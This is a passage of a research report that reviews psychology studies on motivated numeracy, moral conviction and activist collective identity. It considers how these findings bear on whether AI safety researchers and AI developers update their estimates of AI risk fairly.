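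In spring 2013, 1,111 American adults took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average score was 3.7. Each participant then read about an imaginary experiment. One version tested a cream for skin rashes, with these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

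Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. It is tempting to say better, because 223 is much larger than 75 and also much larger than 107. But 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not, so the fair comparison is between percentages:

used the cream: 223 / 298 = 74.8% got better

did not use it: 107 / 128 = 83.6% got better

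The people who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Kahan's team chose the numbers so that both shortcuts, comparing across the top row and comparing down the first column, give the wrong answer.

Some participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, which made the cream look harmful at first glance when it actually helped. Others saw the numbers in a table about gun control, where the rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. Some of these participants also saw the column headings swapped. Each person saw only one of the four versions.

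With the gun table, some people had a reason to like the wrong answer. If the 223 is under "crime fell", people who take the shortcut will conclude that the ban worked, which would please a typical liberal, but the percentages show that it didn't. If the headings are swapped, the shortcut leads to the opposite wrong answer, which would please a typical conservative.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, more than if they had all guessed at random. In the skin cream version, 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, and liberals and conservatives did about equally well. In the gun control version, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right, and politics made a large difference. Kahan's team estimated how much more often partisans answered correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it went against them. The gap was 25 percentage points (margin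 of error ±10) for people who scored three out of nine on the numeracy test and 45 points (±14) for people who scored seven.

This does not show that numerate people made worse mistakes. The next table gives the team's estimates of how many percentage points more likely a high scorer was than a low scorer to answer the gun question correctly.

| | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
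| Correct answer suited their politics | 32 | 21 |
| Correct answer went against their politics | 11 | 3 |

The margins of error are between 16 and 20 points, so the true figures in the bottom row could be zero. Being good with numbers helped people a lot when the right answer was welcome, and little or not at all when it was unwelcome. The gap between the parties grew because numerate people were more likely to find the right answer when they liked it, not because numeracy made either side less accurate.

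Kahan's team suggests that everyone first reaches a quick answer by using the shortcut. People who like that answer stop there, whatever their ability, while those who dislike it look again, though only the numerate ones can find the mistake.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan made two testable claims, that politics affects how people read the table and that it affects numerate people more. The original evidence for the second claim was thin. The difference between the 45-point gap and the 25-point gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. The most numerate tenth of the sample was also only about 110 people, spread over four versions of the table.

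Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave several problems of this kind to 76 students at Brown University. The students did better when the right answer suited their politics, but the more numerate students were no more biased than the others. The main analysis covered only 55 students, and only 1% of the sample was conservative.

Half the students also had to choose between competing explanations of the data, including the correct one, before they answered. Among the numerate students in this group, the gap between welcome and unwelcome problems fell from 25 points to 3. The less numerate students' gap fell from 26 points to 11, but their accuracy also dropped, so they were not reasoning better. The sample was small, so the result only tentatively suggests that numerate people can accept an unwelcome reading once they are shown it.

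Kahan objected when Ballarini and Sloman wrote that they had "failed to replicate" his result. His emails with them appear in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Kahan argued that their study was too small and too different from his to test the claim, and that casual readers would take it as a refutation anyway. Ballarini agreed that they should have used another phrase. Sloman stood by the report and said the data had made him less confident that numerate people are more biased. Gelman and Brandt both sided with Kahan on the wording. Brandt, writing on the website of Kahan's own research project, concluded that one could learn "not much" about the effect from the study either way.

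Bigger studies followed, including one in which Connor and colleagues gave the table to 746 people, most of them British, with a strict immigration policy instead of the gun ban. Politics again affected the answers, but the political gap was no wider among numerate people. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran short of money, so they could have missed a small effect. All participants first spent about ten minutes researching the topic, which might have changed how they read the table.

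Connor and colleagues list four earlier studies that reproduced Kahan's finding. Kahan and Ellen Peters ran one of them, with 1,596 participants. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on guns, health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun laws, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change. But Connor and colleagues also say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", although they found no wider gap among numerate people. Their list is therefore better support for the claim that politics affects how people read evidence than for the claim that numeracy strengthens that effect.

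Several later teams looked for the numeracy effect and didn't find it. Persson and colleagues, who set their analysis plan in advance, reported one such result in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also count Tappin and colleagues in 2021 and Lind and colleagues in 2022 among the failed replications. They add a 2023 study by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, which took account of complaints about the earlier replications and still didn't find the effect. They call the science "hardly settled".

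The claim that politics affects how people read such a table has held up fairly well, but the claim that it affects numerate people more has not, so we can't assume it's true of AI safety researchers or anyone else.

### Prior beliefs or group loyalty?

Even the more robust finding may have little to do with loyalty. The psychologists Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have objected that people on opposite sides of politics also start out with different beliefs about the facts. Experimenters can randomly assign which table each person sees, but not which party they belong to, so a difference between the parties could come from what their members already believed.

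Suppose a woman has read several sound studies suggesting that gun bans don't reduce crime. Before seeing the table, she thinks there is only a one in four chance that a new study will show a ban working, which is odds of 1 to 3. She glances at the table and it seems to show that the ban worked. She knows such tables are confusing, so she treats her first impression as evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 3/2. Then:

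odds that the table really shows the ban working: 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2, a probability of 33%

Suppose a woman expected a ban to fail, and a table seems to show that it worked. She should suspect that she has misread the table, and check it. A man who expected the ban to work would have no such reason to check. This difference can arise even if neither of them cares what their friends think, but to an experimenter who knew only how they voted, it would look like partisan bias.

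Kahan's own data give this objection some support. People with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to get the gun question right when the table showed crime rising under the ban than when it showed crime falling. His team hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views expected a gun ban to be useless. If so, that shared expectation affected answers about as much as party politics affected the answers of people with low numeracy scores, where the gap was 25 points.

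Prior beliefs don't excuse the mistakes, though. People were asked what this particular experiment showed, and anyone who worked out the percentages could answer, whatever they had believed before. The objection is about why people failed to work them out.

With AI risk, prior beliefs and group membership are even harder to separate, because many people joined the safety communities after coming to believe in the danger. An experimenter could relabel Kahan's table again, with rows for AI models trained with or without a new safety method and columns for models that behaved well or badly. If safety researchers made more mistakes than AI developers when the table showed that the method worked, this could simply mean that they had expected it to fail.

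A test for loyalty would again have to compare people with the same expectations but different stakes in being worried, and Kahan's experiments didn't do this. They also didn't separate loyalty to a group from the feeling that holding a belief is a moral duty, which someone could have without belonging to any group.

### Checking only what one dislikes

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre have a different objection. They accept Kahan's account of what numerate people do, but deny that it is motivated reasoning. On their view, numerate people who dislike the quick answer work out the percentages and get the right result, while those who like it don't bother. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* describes this as "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning", because people's wishes affect whether they do the calculation but don't distort it.

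This is a good objection to Kahan's interpretation, but it gives a group of experts less comfort than it might seem to. The earlier examples used ten pieces of evidence, five alarming ones with a likelihood ratio of 2 and five reassuring ones with a ratio of 1/2. Suppose that everyone starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that two of the alarming items and two of the reassuring ones contain errors that make them worthless.

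expert who checks everything: 1/4 × 2³ × (1/2)³ = 1/4, a probability of 20%

expert who checks only reassuring items: 1/4 × 2⁵ × (1/2)³ = 1, a probability of 50%

expert who checks only alarming items: 1/4 × 2³ × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, a probability of 6%

Each expert is right about every error they find. A novice who found none of the errors would count all ten items and stay at 20%, closer to the right answer than either selective expert. The novice is lucky that the errors happen to be evenly divided, but the example shows how skill can do harm when people apply it to only one side. So when a safety researcher criticizes a reassuring paper, one has to ask both whether the criticisms are correct and whether the researcher would have looked as hard at an alarming paper.

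The two selective experts can easily undo the harm by talking to each other. One has found the errors in the reassuring items, and the other has found the errors in the alarming items. If they accept each other's corrections, both are left with three sound items on each side and return to 20%. A group whose members all lean the same way can't do this, however clever they are, because nobody has checked the items that support their shared view.

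### A test designed by rivals

Kahan's table measures whether people can read evidence, but not whether they change their minds. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) measured belief change directly. The team included researchers who had publicly supported rival theories: that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, that the two sides are about the same, and that the extremes are more rigid than the centre. They listed 44 ways psychologists had measured rigidity, and the only one they could agree was a fair test was how far people update when they see evidence.

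In two studies in 2022, researchers asked 6,181 Americans to rate the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, such as that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents or that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read about research supporting each statement, which the researchers attributed to a university that both sides trusted about equally, and rated the statements again. The researchers had tested the statements and sources on another 2,012 people to make sure the materials didn't favour either side.

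Most participants moved towards the evidence. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% rated a statement more accurate after reading the research, while 11% to 25% rated it less accurate. Liberals moved by an average of about 20 points in one study and 15 in the other, and conservatives moved by about 18 and 13.

People with more extreme politics moved slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in political extremity went with 1.0 to 1.5 points less movement, roughly a tenth of the typical change or less. The effects of being conservative were even smaller. The rivals agreed about the numbers but still disagreed about whether such small differences supported their theories.

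A discount of about a tenth can matter if it applies only to unwelcome evidence. In the earlier example, it moved a reader from 20% to 26% over ten items. But Bowes and colleagues' main results combine welcome and unwelcome statements, so they show whether people with extreme views are slow to update in general, not whether they discount unwelcome evidence more. Some of the slowness may also come from the scale, since someone who already rates a welcome statement 95 out of 100 can move up by only five points.

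There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to AI safety. The participants were ordinary citizens, and the authors warn that members of radical groups might behave differently. Participants read a sentence or a short blog post about each statement and gave their second rating in the same session, so some may have changed their rating because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. Nobody checked a month later whether they still held their new view. The experiment also used questions on which few people have built a career, such as whether the economy does better under Democratic presidents.

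Still, this is the most direct evidence here about updating, and it suggests that the stronger claims about political tribalism are exaggerated. If strong group views usually made people ignore evidence, a study of this size should have found an effect of more than a point or so. Stable differences between individuals accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people moved, and their politics explained very little of it. Some people are harder to persuade than others, but knowing how extreme their views are doesn't help much in identifying them.

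### Are clever groups at special risk?

Taken together, these experiments don't show that clever or numerate people are especially likely to protect their group's beliefs. The idea rests mainly on one experiment with an imprecise result, and several later teams, some with careful designs, couldn't find the effect. The argument that AI safety researchers must be fooling themselves because they are so clever therefore rests on weak evidence. It would also apply equally to the engineers who build AI and to sceptical professors, who are presumably just as good with numbers.

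The experiments also don't show that clever people are immune. Even the most numerate participants did much worse when the table was about guns than when it was about skin cream. If numeracy protected people, the gap between the parties should have shrunk as scores rose, but neither Kahan's team nor Connor's reports that it did. A safety researcher who says "we are trained to think about evidence" therefore gives little reason to trust the group's estimate.

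Numeracy may also help less with AI risk than it did with the table. Participants who calculated the percentages could see that the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Nobody can calculate how much a well-behaved model today should lower our estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in 2040, so a reader who objects to a reassuring result may never learn whether the objection was sound.

A group's composition probably matters more than how clever its members are. A safety team could ask someone who thinks the danger is small to review its most alarming results, and an AI company could ask a worried outsider to review its most reassuring ones. This would work only if each side were willing to admit the errors the other found.

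## Experiments on beliefs held as moral convictions

Kahan's team sorted people by their politics and didn't ask whether they felt a moral duty to think as they did. Other psychologists measure moral conviction with the five-point questions described earlier and check whether the answers predict anything that certainty and importance don't. Their work is directly relevant to the weak hypothesis, that people who moralize a belief update less on evidence against it.

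### What moral conviction predicts

Skitka and colleagues, reviewing how moral convictions differ from other strong opinions, report that people tend to experience their moral convictions as facts. Across 21 issues, including abortion and gun control, people with more moral conviction were more likely to regard their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50), even after researchers controlled for other kinds of attitude strength. Someone who experiences a moral conviction about AI as a fact might not notice much difference between "nobody should gamble with our lives" and "the gamble will probably go wrong".

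Moral conviction also weakens the influence of authority. In 2006 the US Supreme Court let states decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide. People's moral convictions about assisted suicide were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. In another study, Mullen and Nadler handed participants a pen with a questionnaire and asked for both back. Participants who had just read about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions stole the pen more often than those who had read about one that supported their convictions.

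Group opinion also has less effect on beliefs held as moral convictions. When Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put people under social pressure to rethink their view of torture, those who saw the issue in more moral terms yielded less.

But resisting a court or a crowd is different from resisting evidence. A court ruling doesn't show whether assisted suicide is right, and a majority can be wrong. Someone with a strong moral conviction about AI might not be swayed if their chief executive stopped worrying, and that could be a virtue. People who worried about AI when most researchers thought the idea was silly needed some independence from their peers.

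The findings on intolerance are more troubling. People sit farther from someone they expect to disagree with them on an issue they moralize, and they think less of politicians willing to compromise on it. A safety researcher who avoids optimists, or a developer who avoids pessimists, could end up with the one-sided evidence described earlier.

### The moral-label experiment

These studies mostly compare people who already differ in moral conviction and may differ in other ways too. Luttrell, Petty and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen people that their attitude had a moral basis, whether or not it did.

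*Making It Moral* (Luttrell, 2016) describes three experiments. Two were about recycling, one with 73 students and the other with 100 people from an online panel. Participants read a short description of recycling programmes and wrote down their thoughts. They then saw what they believed was a computer analysis of those thoughts. Half were told that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs, and half that their thoughts reflected practical concerns. Everyone rated recycling, read an essay against it and rated it again.

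The moral or practical label made no difference to people's ratings before the essay, but those with the moral label changed their minds less afterwards. Mockingbird's *How to Win Voters and Influence People* (2016), a blog post that relays a Washington Post report, gives average final ratings of 7.56 on a nine-point scale for the moral group and 6.88 for the practical group, a difference of about a twelfth of the scale's range.

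The essay in the student experiment may have appealed mainly to practical concerns, which could have made it more persuasive to people who thought their reasons were practical. Luttrell's team therefore added moral arguments for the online panel, and the moral group still changed their views less than the practical group did.

In the other experiment, students considered a plan to require final-year students to pass an exam before graduating. Their opinion of the plan better predicted whether they would sign a petition for it if the researchers had led them to see that opinion as a moral one. Luttrell gives the sample as 138 students, while Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) gives 183.

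In the same press release, Petty says that you can attach the moral label to "nearly any belief and instantly make that belief stronger". The evidence is weaker than that, because groups of about 36 or 50 people give only a rough estimate of such an effect. Everyone in the recycling experiments also got one label or the other, so the moral label may have hardened attitudes, or the practical label may have softened them.

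If the effect is real, friends and colleagues could produce it without meaning to. A newcomer who hears that worrying about AI shows how much she cares about future people gets much the same feedback as the moral group did, and so does an engineer whose manager praises his optimism as compassion for the sick. The experiments don't show how long the effect of such feedback lasts, because the recycling participants gave their final ratings straight after the essay.

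### Lasting attitudes and arguments that get through

Luttrell and Togans measured how stable attitudes were over longer periods when nobody deliberately challenged them. Their five studies covered 19 topics, with gaps of two days to two months between ratings. In one study, 454 students rated alcohol twice, about two months apart. Each extra point on the first rating predicted 0.83 extra points on the second among students who moralized the subject more, compared with 0.67 among those who moralized it less. This difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for certainty, importance and similar measures, but the corresponding results in the other four studies remained significant. The size of the effect varied by topic.

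A person can hold a stable belief without being stubborn, though, since someone who learns nothing new about a risk between March and May should give the same estimate in both months.

In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty found that moral arguments could persuade people who saw an issue as a moral one, while practical arguments did little to persuade them. Among people who didn't see the issue that way, moral arguments worked no better than practical ones and sometimes worse, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

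By analogy, a campaigner might dismiss a good technical result, then lower her p(doom) on hearing that exaggerated warnings frighten children. She would look open-minded in a study of attitudes, but she would have updated for a bad reason, because whether warnings do harm doesn't affect whether they are true.

### Moral and practical warnings about a technology

Luttrell's team labeled attitudes that people already had. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) instead changed the arguments, using topics close to AI: crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms.

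In the first two experiments, American participants read a neutral description of the technology and gave their opinions. A week later, some read the same description again, some read a version with moral arguments against the technology (such as that it was harmful, biased or a violation of liberty), and others read a version with non-moral arguments against it (such as that it was expensive and inefficient). The third experiment had no first survey.

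The table gives each effect as a Cohen's d, which is the difference from the group that read only the neutral description, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, and if d is 0.55, about 65% of the time. The surveillance experiment has two figures for moral arguments because it tested one message about harm and another about liberty.

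| | Surveillance (2,151 people) | Hiring (1,590 people) | Hiring (1,015 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support after moral arguments | −0.44, −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.78 |
| Support after non-moral arguments | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| Moral conviction after moral arguments | +0.24, +0.16 | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Moral conviction after non-moral arguments | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

Moral and non-moral arguments turned people against the technology by similar amounts. But the moral arguments also made people see the issue in more moral terms, while the non-moral ones had a slight opposite effect (−0.10) that could be due to chance. Anger and disgust may drive the moralizing, and conflict with opponents may do the same in activist movements.

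The third experiment also included a bargaining game for real money. Participants chose one of six policies, from full use of the hiring algorithm to none. They believed their partner held the opposite view, and they got a deal only if both chose the same policy. People who had read the moral arguments conceded slightly less than people who had read only the neutral description (d = −0.16). The non-moral arguments made no detectable difference. Readers of the moral arguments also viewed a politician who refused to compromise more favorably.

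The non-moral arguments made people more certain of their view (d = 0.20) but lowered their moral conviction. This is experimental evidence that certainty and moral conviction are distinct.

These results suggest that people who come to worry about AI through accusations like Coxon's might moralize the belief more than people who reach it through a calculation like Irpan's, even if both groups are equally worried. But Kodapanakkal and colleagues didn't then show participants evidence in favour of the technology, so they didn't find out whether the people who moralized more would also have been harder to persuade.

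### Statistics that people refuse to use

People sometimes think it wrong even to consider an argument. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) through sacred values, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods such as money.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe "forbidden base rates". A base rate is how common something is in general, and someone using Bayes' rule would normally start from it. It becomes forbidden when using it deeply offends a religious or political community, as with differences in crime rates between racial groups. In two experiments, the people most committed to racial equality were the least likely to use base rates linked to race, and the angriest at people who did. Those who used such a base rate without realising it then tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded. Tetlock and colleagues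 call the obstacle "not cognitive, but moral", because people may understand the arithmetic and still refuse to do it.

Such a refusal can be reasonable. Courts exclude some informative evidence to be fair, and people have good reason to object when others judge them by statistics about their group.

Another experiment shows how a community might discourage people from even considering an idea. Tetlock's team asked 228 people to judge a hospital manager who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. Participants' outrage averaged 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the manager quickly chose to save the boy, and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. If he had to choose between two dying children, however, people thought better of him for taking his time.

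Seriously considering a low probability of catastrophe could cause the same problem. Suppose a safety researcher spends a week asking whether the risk from AI is only 1%. Colleagues who treat human survival as sacred might think she is looking for an excuse to stop caring, even if she returns to her original estimate of 20%. If she expects that reaction, or would feel ashamed herself, she may never examine the question.

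Refusing to use a base rate can badly distort an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of comparable warnings about new technologies have proved right, and that the evidence specific to AI has a likelihood ratio of 4.

reader who uses the base rate: 1/19 × 4 = 4/19, a probability of 17%

reader who ignores it and starts from even odds: 1 × 4 = 4, a probability of 80%

A reader could honestly reject such a base rate because AI may be too different from earlier technologies, or because nobody would be left to count a warning of human extinction that had come true. One way to check for a moral motive would be to offer the same reader an equally loose comparison that makes AI look dangerous, such as the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived. A reader who rejects the first comparison as too loose should also reject the second.

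The safety communities may not have this taboo, because different groups forbid different things. When Tetlock's team asked political activists about buying and selling organs or adoption rights, socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but the 12 libertarians hardly minded. Effective altruists routinely compare lives with money, and people who swap estimates of human extinction already do something many others would find distasteful. Irpan published his estimate of 2% without apology. For some AI developers, a high estimate may be the forbidden one, since it would mean their work endangers their own children.

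### Overconfidence and avoiding information

Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, suggest that moral convictions might be hard to correct because the people who hold them may be poor judges of their own accuracy and may avoid information that could prove them wrong. Researchers have measured some parts of this account, but others are still guesses.

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking. Experimenters measure it by showing people two patches of dots and asking which has more and how confident they are. People with good metacognition are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Several studies have found that people who do badly on this test tend to be more dogmatic about politics. When they hold a moral conviction, they are also especially unlikely to be influenced by what the rest of the population thinks. In a study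 of climate change, people who were highly confident, or whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, were less likely to correct false beliefs when they saw evidence against climate scepticism. There is also evidence that people are worse at judging their own accuracy on climate facts when the topic is morally charged.

These are associations, and Decety and colleagues say the relationship between metacognition and moral conviction remains unclear. Moral conviction may hinder reflection, or people who reflect badly may be more prone to rigid convictions. Both could be true, or something else could cause both the conviction and the poor reflection.

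The claim that moral conviction makes people avoid information is more speculative. In a French experiment on news headlines, people who felt confident in their judgement were less willing to pay to find out whether it was right. In another experiment, dogmatic people were less willing to pay for helpful information, even when the task had nothing to do with politics. But neither experiment shows that moral conviction has this effect, and Decety and colleagues list it as a question for future research. They also cite a brain-scanning study in which people who resisted changing their beliefs had more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. That is consistent with avoidance, but also with many other explanations.

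### From what should be done to what will happen

The recycling participants rated how good recycling was, and Kodapanakkal's participants said how much they supported a technology. A p(doom) is a probability estimate rather than an attitude, and resistance to changing one doesn't imply resistance to changing the other.

A person's attitude can reasonably stay the same when their estimate of AI risk changes, just as someone whose estimate falls from 20% to 2% can reasonably keep a safety job. A campaigner who thinks no company may impose even a 1% risk of extinction on the public could support a pause in AI development at either figure. A psychologist who measured only that support would miss the change in the campaigner's estimate.

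A person whose opposition to AI doesn't depend on her estimate of the risk has little reason to distort that estimate. Some people go further and say they would keep their view even if the feared harms proved absent. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity, and it may be common among members of the public who oppose AI on moral grounds. The people with the strongest motive to resist reassuring evidence may be those whose moral position depends entirely on the size of the risk, because a low estimate would take away their reason for campaigning. The people whose attitudes are hardest to change could therefore be among those who most easily revise their estimate of the risk.

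Still, some evidence suggests that moral conviction affects beliefs about facts. Skitka and colleagues describe a study that followed voters through a US presidential campaign. Voters who had stronger moral convictions about the candidates early in the campaign later saw more harm in electing the one they opposed. Decety and colleagues mention a survey of social psychologists, in which those who thought it harmful to spread research on genetic causes of sex differences were also less likely to accept that such causes might exist. The causation could run either way, since people who think a claim is false may worry more about the harm it does.

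The closest evidence comes from seven online experiments with 3,570 people in France, which Decety and colleagues also describe. The researchers measured how far participants saw gender equality as a moral imperative and as part of who they were, which is close to what this report means by moral identity. Participants then judged scientific reports on whether universities discriminate in hiring. Those with a stronger moral commitment to gender equality found research reporting discrimination against women more convincing, and their prior beliefs didn't fully explain this. They were also more likely to conclude that there was discrimination against women when the evidence they were shown contradicted that conclusion.

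This makes the weak hypothesis more plausible for AI risk, because the question was about facts and the researchers accounted for prior beliefs. But they compared people who already differed in moral commitment, and judging a report is different from revising a probability. Kodapanakkal's experiments are another reason for caution, because moral and non-moral arguments both made people see the technology as riskier but changed moral conviction in opposite directions. So perceived risk doesn't simply rise and fall with moral conviction.

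Kodapanakkal's method could help show whether studies of attitudes are a good guide to how people update on AI risk. An experimenter could use moral arguments to make one group worried about AI and practical arguments to make another group equally worried, then show both the same reassuring results. Before and after seeing the results, everyone would give a probability of catastrophe and say whether they supported a pause. The attitude studies would be a poor guide if the moral group kept its support for a pause but lowered its probability as much as the other group did.

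## Studies of how activist movements form a shared identity

Kodapanakkal's participants only read a few paragraphs about a technology. People who join a movement also gain friends, colleagues and opponents, who can affect what a belief means to them. Sociologists and psychologists have studied this mostly among protesters. Their work helps explain how a belief can become part of being a good person, and what a movement gains when it does.

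### Why movements need a "we"

Collective identity is the shared sense of "we" among members of a group or movement. *Collective Identity and Social Movements* (Polletta and Jasper, 2001) defines it as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a wider community, category, practice or institution. People can feel this connection to others they have never met, and it may or may not become part of their personal identity.

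Movements need a shared identity because joining one often makes little sense for a self-interested person. If campaigners win a pause in AI development, everyone benefits, including those who stayed at home, and one more person outside a company's office hardly changes the odds. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in the 1960s. A shared identity is one answer to it, because people will turn up for a group they feel part of even when they could leave the work to others.

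Simon and Klandermans argued in 2001 that a group's identity becomes politicized when its members recognise a shared grievance, then blame an opponent for it, and then try to win over the wider society. Pause campaigners have done all three, since they fear a catastrophe, blame AI companies and appeal to voters. Blaming an opponent probably does the most to make the issue a moral one, because it is hard to say that a company is gambling with people's lives without also calling it wrong, whereas a seismologist can forecast a deadly earthquake without accusing anybody.

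### Joining before believing

In *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson found that American anti-abortion activists had often joined the movement before they were convinced of its views. He collected 82 life histories from activists and also interviewed people with similar backgrounds who had stayed out of the movement.

Shields's review, *The Accidental Activists*, reports that only 13% of the pro-life activists, or about 11 people, were "self-starters" whose convictions led them to contact an organisation. About half had been ambivalent about abortion or in favour of abortion rights before they took part. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness* reports that 23% supported abortion rights when they attended their first event and 20% were undecided. One woman first went to a legislative hearing because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to. Lehigh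 University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* reports that others went along with roommates or relatives and barely knew what the event was about.

Daniel Cere, who reviewed the book for Commonweal in 2009, describes how people usually become activists. Someone reaches a turning point, such as a move, a marriage or retirement, and meets a member of the movement through ordinary life. They go to a meeting or do some volunteer work, mainly for the company, and only then develop firm beliefs about abortion. One in five activists also found their religious faith during or after recruitment.

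Cere thinks Munson is only partly right about the early stage. In Cere's view, a first event offers newcomers pleasant company but also invites them to identify with the group, which begins a kind of conversion. If Cere is right, identity and belief may grow together, and asking which came first could be misleading.

The figures also rely on activists' memories of what they thought years earlier, and converts may remember having been further from the cause than they were. The study can't show how often a first event changes a person's mind, because its 82 activists would not include someone who went to one rally, disliked it and never returned.

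If action often comes before belief, some members' beliefs may rest more on friendship than on argument. Refuting the argument might then have little effect, because it wasn't what brought them into the movement. But how someone came to a belief doesn't determine how they will treat evidence against it. A student who joins an AI safety reading group to make friends may learn the arguments there and weigh them well. She should be careful, though, about counting her new friends' opinions as evidence. If ten of them put the risk at 20% because they all read the same essay, she should count that as one opinion.

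In the effective altruism survey, more engaged people rated AI risk a higher priority, and Munson's finding suggests that involvement may have raised their concern. But aelerinya became convinced of the danger before changing careers, and Irpan worked through his list of questions before he switched teams. To find out whether conviction or involvement usually comes first in AI safety, researchers would have to ask newcomers for their estimates of the risk before their first event and again a year later.

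### What predicts taking part

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, studied how much collective identity affects what people do. They combined results from 182 independent samples of people who could have protested against some disadvantage to their group, and looked at three possible motives: a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed (efficacy), and identification with the group. The table gives the average correlation of each motive with taking part, which here includes supporting or intending action as well as acting. Short-term grievances include a rise in tuition fees, and lasting ones include discrimination against women.

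| | All samples | Short-term grievance | Lasting grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.38 means that identity accounts for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in how much people take part. Identifying with a movement predicted participation better (0.43) than identifying with the disadvantaged group (0.34). All the correlations were weaker when researchers measured what people had done (0.21 to 0.30) than when they asked what people intended to do (0.36 to 0.37).

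Van Zomeren and colleagues' social identity model of collective action describes how these motives fit together. In the model, identity makes people more likely to act, both directly and by making them feel more injustice and more hope of success. They estimated the strength of each link from 27 samples with 3,084 people. In the sums below, a value of 0.21 means that people one standard deviation higher in identification are 0.21 standard deviations higher in taking part.

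direct link from identity to action: 0.21

through injustice: 0.26 × 0.28 = 0.073

through efficacy: 0.19 × 0.28 = 0.053

total: 0.21 + 0.073 + 0.053 ≈ 0.34

People's feelings about their treatment and beliefs about their chances of success account for over a third of the link between identity and action. Most of the underlying studies were surveys, but the link also appeared in studies that manipulated identity or measured it before action (0.30).

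In *On conviction's collective consequences*, Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2012) surveyed 90 Dutch students about a planned rise in tuition fees. Students with stronger moral convictions about the fees were more willing to act (a correlation of 0.52), angrier (0.53) and more attached to the student protest movement (0.45). But moral conviction was almost uncorrelated with how strongly they identified with students in general (0.05). If AI is similar, people with stronger moral convictions about its danger should identify more with a safety movement, but not particularly with computer scientists.

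That study measured moral conviction broadly, including whether the opinion was important to the student and whether it reflected who they were. Skitka and colleagues would want to keep these separate from moral conviction. A second study found that moral conviction also predicted actual participation. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, then tested all four motives on a much larger body of research, with 403 samples and about 123,000 people. The four motives held up across different groups and cultures, with some variation.

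This research explains why people take part in a movement, not whether they are right. A movement against a real danger and a movement against an imaginary one could produce the same correlations. But people who identify more with a group also tend to believe more strongly in its efficacy, which is partly a factual question. They may be too hopeful because they want their side to win, or they may be right because groups with committed members achieve more. For pause campaigners, this suggests checking for bias in their estimates of both how likely a catastrophe is and how likely a campaign is to prevent it.

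### When opponents turn hostile

Moral conviction can also grow because of what the other side does. D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021) tested this in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, using the Dutch dispute over Black Pete, Saint Nicholas's helper in a children's festival, who is traditionally played in blackface. The participants in their three experiments all opposed changing the tradition.

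Participants rated their moral conviction on a five-point scale, read an invented news story about activists who wanted to change Black Pete, and then rated their conviction again. The activists planned a friendly public debate in one version of the story and "intimidation, provocation, and, if necessary, violence" in the other. In both, they had the same aim and gave the same reason for it.

| Change in moral conviction | 173 people | 155 people | 495 people |
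|---|---|---|---|
| After the hostile plan | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| After the friendly plan | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Estimated effect of hostility | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The bottom row adjusts for people's earlier moral conviction. These effects are small, accounting for 1% to 5% of the variation that remains after that adjustment. In the first experiment, more of the gap came from a drop in how much people moralized the issue after reading about the friendly plan. Reading about friendly opponents may have calmed them down, but the experiment had no neutral story for comparison, so the drop may have come from answering the same questions twice.

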